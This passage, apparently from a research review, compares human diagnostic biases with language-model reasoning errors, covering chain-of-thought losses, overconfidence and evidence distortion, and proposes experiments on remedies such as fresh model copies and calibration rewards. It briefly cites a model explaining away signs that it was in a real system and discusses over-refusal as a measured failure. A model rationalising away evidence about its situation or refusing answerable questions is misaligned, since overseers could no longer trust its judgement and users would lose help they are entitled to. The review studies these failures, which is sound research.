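The results fit this explanation, but six tasks are too few to test it well. The cup test had only 100 problems, and the models got 31% to 42% right when guessing would give 25%, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop in accuracy. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their changes to the tasks may have removed whatever made deliberation harmful for people. Deliberation might also have hurt the models' performance on an apartment test that limited their memory.

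To check whether the psychological literature had helped them find harmful cases, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without a chain of thought. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and none had a larger average loss. This calculation treats the 50 results as independent, although they came from only six tasks and many involved the same models. Using the literature to choose tasks still seems to work better than choosing them at random, but the odds are less extreme than the calculation implies.

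The face task also shows how uncertain a human finding can be. In the original 1990 experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Of those who later described the robber's face, 38% picked him out of a set of photographs, compared with 64% of those who didn't. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that 22 laboratories repeated this with a similar delay before the description and found a drop of 16 percentage points. When people described the face immediately after the video, 31 laboratories found a drop of only 4 points. People may have done worse because describing the face interfered with their memory of it. That can't easily explain the models' loss, because the models still had the first picture available when they chose.

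### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have repeated all six tasks on 2026 models, but several studies have tested similar tasks. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) asked models about the positions of objects in images, such as which of two overlapping shapes was in front. On the main set of questions, a short chain of thought reliably lowered accuracy in six of eight open models, by 1 to 9 points. That set included a group of artificial scenes in which the front shape was always drawn larger. Without those scenes, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

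The strongest closed models did not have this problem. On a harder set of overlapping shapes, a chain of thought changed Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy from 85.2% to 84.7%, GPT-6 Astra's from 91.3% to 93.2% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 96.7% to 96.9%. Some models gave their direct answers at their lowest reasoning setting rather than with reasoning off, so the comparison may miss some of the effect. These results still give little reason to expect the large losses of 2024 in current models.

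Results on letters and hidden rules are less encouraging, though none of these tests closely matches the tasks Liu and colleagues used. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes with reasoning on, while reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) had models infer the rules of altered games from examples. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%. This resembles the trouble with exceptions, but the study compared different models rather than the same model with reasoning on and off.

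### The same error from a different cause

People and models may make the same error for different reasons, so a remedy that works on people may fail on models. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that similar answers can come from fundamentally different processes.

Liu and colleagues print a chain of thought from the letter-string task in which GPT-4o wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, when they had between five and seven. The model then rejected a valid string because it had six. A person who tried to state the rules might also settle on a wrong one, but would be unlikely to miscount such short strings. Models process text in tokens, which can make letters hard to count, so some of GPT-4o's loss of accuracy may have a cause that people don't share.

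*MIRAGE* (2024) found that models infer patterns mostly by comparing a new case with similar examples, and rarely by applying a rule they have stated. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that when models reasoned their way to a right answer in such tasks, the rule they wrote was often wrong and the right answer came from an unstated judgement. Asking a model for a chain of thought instead of a direct answer may therefore make it rely on a rule it writes badly rather than a comparison it does well.

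Zhang tested the cause of the losses on images more directly. In one experiment, seven open models answered questions about left and right in photographs. Mirroring a photograph should reverse the answer. When the models answered directly, mirroring lowered the rate of answers that matched the original photograph by an average of 70 points. When Zhang kept the description a model had written for the original photograph, the rate fell by only 3 points, because the models were taking their answers from their own descriptions and mostly ignoring the image.

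Showing the models the image again raised their accuracy by at most 0.8 points, whereas a witness who has described a face would surely benefit from seeing it again. Some of the losses also came from a mistake that few people would make. In 24% of the cases where reasoning turned a right answer about overlapping shapes into a wrong one, the model had described the scene correctly and then drawn the wrong conclusion. For example, it might write that F was in front of K and then deny that K was behind F.

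In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested a new prediction based on a shared cause. If reasoning disrupts the use of learned statistical patterns, as it seems to with letter strings, it should also weaken stereotyped associations. They asked models to pair words about careers or families with male or female names, for example, and scored the answers from 0 (no stereotyping) to 1 (complete stereotyping). Across 15 stereotypes, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 when it reasoned. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.41, while the reasoning model o3 averaged 0.13. The scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

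Apsel and Jones then used words with no social content. People rate "cause" as neutral, for example, but it tends to appear near words for bad things, such as "damage" and "illness". Reasoning did not weaken these associations in the same way, so a general disruption of statistical patterns can't explain the result. Reasoning may instead have made some models more likely to apply what developers had taught them about stereotypes. Two of the four model families behaved as predicted, but probably not for the reason that motivated the prediction.

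Knowing the cause of a failure can lead to a fix. In the vehicle task, telling GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate helped, but it still labelled all ten vehicles correctly in only 11 of 30 trials. When Liu and colleagues also told it to check whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate, it did so by the second round in all 15 trials. But they could write that instruction only because they already knew the solution. A similar hint about adjacent pairs of letters raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the letter strings only to 68%, far below its accuracy without a chain of thought.

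### Which findings are likely to transfer

A finding about people is likely to transfer to language models if both share its cause and experiments on models agree with it. It transfers partially if only some of the causes or results match. Transfer is doubtful if models lack the cause, or if the evidence on models is absent or contradicts the finding.

The case for extending findings about people to language models is strongest for overconfidence and for the link between slow answers and errors. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which models' wrong answers used 225% more tokens than their right ones. The link could still be weaker in models than in people, since models often reason too long about simple problems and too little about complex ones, according to Hu and colleagues.

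That study also complicates the comparison with premature closure. It found 418% more changes of direction in wrong answers than in correct ones, and concluded that models abandon lines of reasoning too early. Doctors who close prematurely make a different mistake: they accept an answer too soon. Models do often answer before they have enough information, but a habit of answering may explain this better than either of the disputed human causes.

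The evidence on distortion is mixed as well. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) found that models that read two conflicting passages generally favoured the one that agreed with what they already knew, and larger models did so more strongly. The models could already answer the test questions correctly, so this preference was often justified. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), later evidence tended to outweigh earlier evidence, which is not what we would expect if an early favourite controlled how models read the rest. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that suggested answers influenced models even after the models had worked out that the suggestions were invalid. This failure to discard bad evidence doesn't require a favourite answer.

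Researchers have yet to show that a model becomes less confident after explaining a mechanism, and self-critical explanations are not a substitute for measuring that change. In Lee's study, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes far more often than the other models when explaining its choices, but it also began 108 of its 114 explanations with thanks. Its self-criticism may have been partly a polite writing style.

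General advice to slow down doesn't help doctors, but the equivalent often helps models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared two small models with and without a chain of thought on 25 tasks. The chain of thought raised average accuracy by 23 points in one model and 25 in the other, and it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 9% to 85%. Accuracy fell on only two or three tasks, including recommending films. However, a model answering directly has much less chance to work through a problem than a doctor has on a quick first reading. Raising the effort of a model that already reasons is a closer comparison, and the results of doing so are more mixed. More reasoning also doesn't fix some errors. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources with dubious figures influenced four models about as much as sources with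 plausible methods, whether or not the models reasoned first.

| Finding about people | Transfer to models | Ground for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Excess certainty | Likely, on hard questions | Hard questions and rewards for guessing affect both, and most tests find it in models. |
| Stopping too soon | Partial | Models often answer too early, but perhaps from a habit of answering. |
| Evidence distortion | Partial | Models sometimes explain away contrary evidence, but later evidence often outweighs earlier evidence. |
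| Fall in confidence after explaining | Doubtful | No one has shown it in models, which tend to rate their own answers more highly. |
| Link between slow answers and errors | Likely | Hard questions take more work and cause more errors for both. |
| Failure of general advice to slow down | Doubtful | A chain of thought gives a model more computation and often makes it more accurate. |

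## Remedies tried on people, and which to test on language models

Only trials on language models can show whether a remedy works on them. Trials on people can still help researchers choose which remedies to test first, because some popular ones have failed even in people.

### Teaching doctors about biases

Some courses try to reduce diagnostic errors by teaching doctors to recognise the biases that may cause them. A typical course defines anchoring, premature closure and other biases, gives examples, and suggests ways for doctors to notice them in their own reasoning. Hartigan and colleagues describe a course that improved internal medicine residents' knowledge of biases, but after a year of it the residents still spotted an average of fewer than three of the eight biases in a set of videos. The course's designers did not check whether the residents made fewer errors.

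Three trials checked whether training reduced errors, and none found that it did. Two of the trials trained medical students during an emergency medicine placement and then tested them on written cases. The third held a workshop for family medicine residents, and their supervisors saw no change afterwards in how well the residents recognised biases or how accurate their diagnoses were.

Hartigan and colleagues also report an exception, a randomized trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about thinking errors and how to avoid them made fewer mistakes in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. The researchers had written the test cases around particular errors, which may have made those errors easier to recognise than they would be in a clinic.

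This kind of teaching helps only doctors who suspect a mistake, so it doesn't help those who feel sure of a diagnosis. Language models probably have the same problem. Their training data includes a great deal about cognitive bias, and DeepSeek V4 wrote fluently about stereotypes while matching most of Lee's texts to the wrong people. A warning about bias is therefore a poor candidate for a remedy, but it would make a useful control. If a more elaborate remedy improves a model's answers no more than a warning does, its additional parts aren't helping.

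### Lists of biases and lists of diagnoses

Checklists for doctors come in two kinds. A debiasing checklist contains questions about the doctor's own thinking, such as whether they have allowed for the flaws of quick judgement. A diagnosis checklist lists the diseases that can cause the patient's complaint.

Shimizu and colleagues compared the two checklists in 2013. They had 188 Japanese medical students diagnose five written cases unaided, then again with one checklist, then with the other. The trial is listed in *Content-Specific Checklists*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

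| Order of the checklists | Right unaided | Right after the debiasing checklist | Right after the diagnosis checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing checklist first | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| Diagnosis checklist first | 53% | 60% | 59% |

The students' second attempts give the fairest comparison, because by then everyone had read each case once. Accuracy rose by 6 points with the diagnosis checklist and by 2 with the debiasing one. However, the two groups came from different universities, and the diagnosis checklist made students slightly worse on the two easiest cases.

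*Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (2019) tested both kinds of checklist on 61 residents and cardiology fellows reading ECGs. Hartigan and colleagues report that the debiasing checklist did not reduce errors overall.

A diagnosis checklist may help only because it contains the answer. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested this on 90 students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness and could order up to 30 tests per patient. Some students received a list of 17 diseases that included the right one for only half of their cases, and they knew it might be missing.

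| What students received | Right diagnosis | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 2 min 59 s |
| An instruction to write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 3 min 28 s |
| The instruction and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s |
| The instruction and a list without the right diagnosis | 43% | 4 min 20 s |

Only the rise to 75% was statistically reliable. If the 6-point loss from an incomplete list is also real, a list does more good than harm when it contains the right diagnosis for at least 19% of patients, because 26 × 0.19 is about equal to 6 × 0.81. Most sensible lists would easily exceed 19%, but they would make diagnosis less accurate for patients with unusual diseases.

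None of the aids changed how many tests the students ordered or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The list evidently gave students an idea they had not thought of but did not make them investigate further.

Doctors may do better still if they acquire the knowledge in advance. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues tested this in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020). They had 91 Brazilian residents compare diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea, with feedback. A week later they brought one disease to the residents' attention, then showed them similar-looking patients who had something else. According to the summary on PSNet, the agency's patient safety site, residents who had not studied the relevant group of diseases were twice as likely to wrongly diagnose the disease they had just encountered.

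These results favour supplying knowledge rather than warnings, but current models already know the diseases on a typical diagnosis list. They also tend to pick an option from a list even when none is right, as Handler and colleagues found with altered exam questions. Tests of diagnosis lists on models should therefore include many lists that omit the right answer. A list of findings to obtain before answering seems more promising, since it would directly address the failure of the model that diagnosed pneumonia without requesting a blood count.

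### Deliberate reflection

Silvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed a more demanding remedy called deliberate reflection. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, set out the steps:

1. Read the case and give a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it, the findings that speak against it, and the findings one would expect but that are absent.
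3. Name an alternative diagnosis and make the same three lists for it, then do this for another.
4. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

For the woman with "heart failure", the doctors would have listed her breathlessness and raised blood marker as evidence for their diagnosis, and her weight loss as evidence against it. By the third day, they could have added to the evidence against it that she had barely responded to treatment, though they would expect a patient with heart failure to respond.

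Trials of the procedure have had mixed results. The table gives the Rotterdam residents' scores as shares of the maximum on four cases.

| Trial | Participants | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamede and colleagues, 2010 | 18 second-year residents | 39% | 51% |
| Mamede and colleagues, 2010 | 18 first-year residents | 51% | 58% |
| Costa Filho and colleagues | 33 students who reflected | 46% | 50% |
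| Costa Filho and colleagues | 28 students who did a crossword | 40% | 38% |
| Lambe and colleagues | Students asked for two alternatives | 49% | 42% |
| Lambe and colleagues | Students asked for six alternatives | 45% | 41% |

Mamede, van Gog and colleagues ran the Rotterdam trial, *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). Residents quickly diagnosed cases that resembled ones they had just seen but had a different cause. They then reflected on the same cases, and their accuracy improved in both year groups. But reflection always came second, and no group reread the cases without reflecting, so some of the gain may have come from rereading.

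*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) included a control group. Brazilian students diagnosed 12 pictures of skin conditions, then spent three and a half minutes per picture either reflecting or, in the control group, looking for unrelated medical words in a crossword. The students who reflected finished 11 points ahead of the control group, but they had started about 5 points ahead. It is fairer to compare how much each group changed, which shows that reflection added about 6 points, a difference that was still statistically reliable.

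Reflection did not reliably improve the students' calibration. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 15 points in students who reflected and 20 in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. On the six hardest pictures, the gap was 37 points with reflection and 35 without it. Writing down evidence against a diagnosis therefore did much less to correct these students' confidence than Koriat and colleagues' results suggest.

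In the largest of these trials, reflection did not help. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had 186 medical students diagnose four written cases (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*). The control group gave only a first impression and got 47% right. Students in the reflection groups changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one 30 times and a right one to a wrong one 40 times.

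Those students listed the right diagnosis in about 71% of cases but made it their final answer in only about 42%. Kämmer and colleagues found a smaller gap. Their students who wrote down alternatives without a list included the right diagnosis 69% of the time and chose it 53% of the time. Naming alternatives is not enough for someone who doesn't know the diseases well enough to tell which one fits best.

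Doctors with more knowledge seem to benefit more from reflection. *From Classroom to Clinic* (Rosen, Kartik and Vella-Baldacchino, 2025) describes a trial in which 79 orthopaedic residents read cases that included another doctor's diagnosis. When that diagnosis was misleading, residents who reflected accepted it 17.6% of the time, and the others 25.9%. When it was right, reflection raised accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%, so the residents had not simply become more suspicious.

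Across trials, guided reflection improves diagnosis by an average of about 0.38 standard deviations. PSNet's *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* summarises a broader analysis of 26 studies, which found small improvements from reasoning tools in general.

People don't readily adopt the procedure as a habit. Kuhn and colleagues taught it to 28 general practice residents, who studied worked examples and explained the steps on video. One to three weeks later, they were not reliably more accurate on new cases than 28 residents who had only practised diagnosing. When they thought aloud, 31% of their ideas concerned contrary evidence or alternative diagnoses, compared with 29% in the other group.

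A developer can use a prompt to make a model write out every step on every case, so the model won't forget the procedure. But it might list contrary findings without the list affecting its answer, especially if it has already committed to one. Deliberate reflection is worth testing on models, but only against the same amount of unguided reasoning, because models often improve with extra reasoning of any kind. None of the human trials in the table made that comparison.

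### Considering the opposite

Deliberate reflection begins after a first diagnosis, but a simpler remedy applies while someone is still reading the evidence. *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes the best-known test of this remedy, which Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston published in 1984.

The participants had strong views for or against the death penalty and read studies on whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

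Asking people to be fair had no effect. Supporters of the death penalty still thought the evidence favoured it, and opponents still thought the evidence was against it. People who considered the opposite no longer gave higher ratings to studies they agreed with, and their views did not become more extreme. Stafford concludes that people want to be fair but need a method.

The death penalty question had no right answer, so the experiment measured even-handedness rather than accuracy. The instruction also came close to revealing how the researchers would judge people's ratings, and some people may have evened out their ratings to comply. But Lord and colleagues also reduced the bias without any instruction, by giving people material that made them think of the opposite possibility. A parallel experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality had similar results.

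Researchers can actually run the thought experiment on a language model by showing one copy a study and another copy the same study with its result reversed, then comparing how the copies rate its methods. If the ratings differ, the model is judging the methods by the result. Adding the instruction to consider the opposite should shrink the difference, which researchers can measure without relying on what the model writes about its own fairness.

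Prompts that ask models to be more cautious have had limited success so far. Handler and colleagues' safety prompt reduced premature answers but left many. The models Kesmen and colleagues tested often missed a second disease despite an instruction to keep looking. That instruction may have helped somewhat, but the researchers did not run the same consultations without it. An instruction to consider the opposite is more specific than either prompt and takes only a sentence or two, so it is worth testing.

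### A second judgement

Averaging several people's guesses usually gives a better estimate than one person's guess, because some of their errors cancel out. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked whether one person can get some of the same benefit. Participants made an estimate, assumed it was wrong, thought about why, and used those reasons to make a second estimate. The researchers call this dialectical bootstrapping.

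The average of the two estimates was 4.1% more accurate than the first one, according to the British Psychological Society. Participants who simply made two best estimates gained only 0.3% from averaging. Critics replied that people who receive no special instruction often repeat their first answer, which limits what averaging can do. When the critics measured accuracy in ways that did not depend on how often people repeated themselves, the difference between the groups disappeared. People may repeat an answer because they know they can't improve on it.

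Averaging two estimates helps more when their errors are less similar. If the errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of *r*, the averaged estimate has a mean squared error (1 + *r*)/2 times that of a single estimate. Averaging the guesses of two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would cut the mean squared error by 40%. If one person guesses twice, the errors might have a correlation of 0.9, and averaging would cut it by only 5%.

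Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports that the longer people waited between two guesses, the less correlated their errors were and the more they gained from averaging. But averaging even a very large number of guesses by one person would apparently leave about half the error of the first guess, while going from one person to ten removed about 90% of the error.

Diagnoses such as pneumonia and an embolism can't be averaged, so a second diagnosis has to help by exposing a disagreement that someone then investigates. Hartigan and colleagues report that independent second readings of mammograms modestly increased the number of breast cancers detected. In another study they describe, patients had fewer adverse events when emergency physicians systematically checked one another's cases.

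A fresh copy of a language model can review an answer with no memory of having given it and no reason to defend it. Even a doctor who waits a month before reviewing their own answer can't fully do this. But the copy has the same network as the original, so it shares every gap and misconception in what the original learned. Taking a vote over parallel attempts has the same limit. A different model would share fewer of these gaps and misconceptions.

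There is already some evidence that a fresh reader helps. Anthropic's copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the signs of a real system that the original had explained away. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui found that 14 models often failed to correct an error in their own output that they did correct when it came from a user. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of that difference, so a fresh copy may sometimes use more compute than the improvement requires. Removing earlier work can also do harm, as it did on Li and colleagues' programming tasks.

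The fresh copy should also receive the raw record, including the findings that the original model treated as unimportant. If the original summarises the evidence instead, the answer it favoured may shape the summary and so reach the fresh copy, just as the words "heart failure" passed from one doctor to the next.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Feedback quickly improved the calibration of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers, but only on similar questions. Khan and colleagues write that experts have called for systematic feedback to improve doctors' calibration, but that doctors have few incentives to adopt it. Hospitals would also have to find out what happened to patients who never came back.

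A developer can build the feedback into a model's training, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. Its reward is *y* − (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Suppose option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B has a 40% chance. Answering A with 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.36, while answering B with 40% confidence gives 0.16. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence.

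The reward needs the Brier penalty because a point for a right answer would not, by itself, discourage a model from stating 100% confidence every time. It also needs the point, since a model scored only on the Brier penalty could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues report that this reward greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy, while the ordinary right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse. This supports the idea that models become overconfident partly because their training ignores stated confidence. Unlike the human volunteers, the models also improved on question sets they had not trained on. Those questions also had checkable answers, so the result may not extend to a consultation or a long computer task. A model can also state a well-calibrated confidence of 40% and then act as if it were certain, unless something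 makes its actions depend on that number.

Developers who can't retrain a model can adjust the confidence it reports. If the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, a program can display 70% instead. This corrects the calibration gap on similar questions, but it doesn't help anyone tell which answers are right.

### Which remedies to test first

The ranking below weighs evidence from models most, then human trials, then how few resources a test would need. It includes explaining a mechanism before stating confidence, which makes people less sure of their understanding but hasn't been properly tested on models yet.

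| Rank | Remedy | Evidence from people | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fresh copy reads the evidence | Second readers find some missed cancers | Copies recognised evidence that the original model explained away |
| 2 | Rewarding calibrated confidence | Feedback works, but only on similar questions | It has already worked on models, but requires training them |
| 3 | Deliberate reflection | Small average gain, with some null results | A prompt can enforce every step |
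| 4 | Considering the opposite | It made readers more even-handed | It is cheap, and researchers can really reverse the evidence |
| 5 | Explaining before stating confidence | It makes people less sure of themselves | It is cheap, but models may become surer instead |
| 6 | A list of possible diagnoses | It helps when it contains the answer | Models tend to choose from faulty lists |
| 7 | Teaching about biases | Little or no effect on errors | Models already know the material |

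The top two remedies are nearly tied. Damani and colleagues have already run the basic experiment on rewards, and the next step is for developers to repeat it on their strongest models and on longer tasks. Anyone with access to a model can test the other remedies, and three experiments seem especially useful.

All three need a check for whether the model refuses too often, since a model can avoid wrong answers by refusing more. Each experiment should include questions the model can and should answer, and the researchers should decide beforehand how many extra refusals on those questions they would accept.

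### Rating, explaining and rating again

Ratings on Rozenblit and Keil's seven-point scale can't be checked against a right answer, so researchers could instead ask a model for the probability that experts will accept its explanation of, say, how a lock works. One copy of the model would give this probability before explaining, and another would give it after. Experts who haven't seen the probabilities would then grade the explanations.

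As a control, other copies would write an explanation of similar length about an unrelated mechanism before rating the lock.

The outcome measure is the change in Brier score compared with the change in the control group. If the experts accept half of the explanations, a model that starts with 85% confidence in each one has a starting score of about 0.37.

| Confidence after explaining | Brier score | Interpretation |
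|---|---|---|
| 70% for all explanations | 0.29 | The model is more cautious |
| 90% for accepted ones, 30% for rejected ones | 0.05 | The model can detect its own gaps |

If the score improves no more than in the control group, explaining is not a remedy for overconfidence. An improvement that comes only from lowering every rating would also count against it, because a program could lower the ratings without any explanation.

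To check whether the exercise makes the model decline too often, the researchers would ask a practical question about each mechanism, such as what happens if one part of the lock jams, and let the model decline to answer. It should decline more often about mechanisms it explained badly. If it also starts declining about those it explained well, the exercise has only made it more likely to decline in general.

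### Reflection against the same amount of free reasoning

For this experiment, researchers would choose medical cases that the model often gets wrong despite knowing the diseases involved. The model would reason about each case and give a first diagnosis. The researchers would then continue two copies of the conversation. They would tell the model to follow the steps of deliberate reflection in one copy and, as a control, only to keep thinking about the case in the other.

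The two copies should write roughly the same number of tokens. The simplest way is to run the reflection first, count its tokens, and give the control copy that budget. Some control copies will finish early, and forcing them to continue may make their answers worse, so the researchers should also report the results for copies that used most of their budget without being forced. A third copy could receive a warning about bias, to show how much any reminder helps.

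The main outcome is the share of wrong final diagnoses. Suppose free reasoning leaves 70% of these hard cases wrong, and reflection would reduce that to 60%. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.7 − 0.6)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The formula requires 353 cases per group, and a slightly more exact version requires 356. To detect a fall of only 5 points, to 65%, the experiment would need nearly 1,400 per group.

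These must be different cases. Running 36 cases ten times each would also produce 360 answers per group, but the result would depend heavily on which 36 cases the researchers happened to choose.

The experiment needs fewer cases when both groups get the same ones. If only the reflecting copy is right in 20% of cases and only the control copy is right in 10%, their accuracy again differs by 10 points, but comparing the copies case by case would require only about 235 cases in total, instead of 710.

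Reflection would fail the test if it left as many wrong diagnoses as free reasoning did. The researchers should also count how often each copy corrected a wrong first diagnosis and how often it abandoned a right one, since Lambe and colleagues' students abandoned right diagnoses slightly more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Both copies should be free to say that the information is insufficient. The researchers would add a set of cases and remove the decisive finding from half of them. A good remedy would increase abstention on these incomplete cases and barely change it on the complete ones, for example raising it by no more than 2 percentage points.

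### Reading evidence fresh or in context

The experiment on fresh copies needs evidence whose strength the researchers know. They could invent two diseases and tell the model how common each finding is in both. If a rash occurs in 40% of patients with one disease and 20% of patients with the other, seeing a rash should double the odds of the first disease, whatever odds the model gave before.

The early findings would favour one disease, and the model would write out its reasoning and name a leading diagnosis. It would then receive several findings that favour neither disease or point to the other one. For each, it would state how much more common the finding is in one disease than in the other. Several kinds of reader would see the same findings:

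| Reader | What it sees before each new finding | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | All earlier findings and its own reasoning | The effect to explain |
| Fresh copy | All earlier findings, without the reasoning | The influence of the reasoning |
| Fresh copy with the reasoning in the user's message | All earlier findings and the same reasoning | The influence of authorship |
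| Fresh copy with irrelevant text | All earlier findings and unrelated text of equal length | The influence of length |

The fresh copy that isn't given the reasoning tests the remedy, and the original model is the control. Every reader gets the same findings, so a difference between their answers can't come from one having more evidence, as it could in Anthropic's comparison.

The outcome is how far each reader misjudges the strength of a finding in favour of the leading diagnosis. Researchers should also record the final diagnosis, since a small distortion may never change it. If the original model reads the findings as accurately as the fresh copy, its earlier reasoning is not distorting how it reads the evidence, and a fresh reader offers no benefit here. If both make the same mistakes, the problem is the model's knowledge or arithmetic. If the copy with irrelevant text does as badly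 as the original, a shorter record might help as much as a new reader.

A fresh copy could look good just by disagreeing, so in half of the cases the leading diagnosis should be right and the later findings should support it. The researchers would count how often the fresh copy rejects that diagnosis or says it can't decide, despite sufficient evidence. Staff at a hospital or a software company have to deal with each of these false alarms, and they will soon ignore a copy that raises too many.
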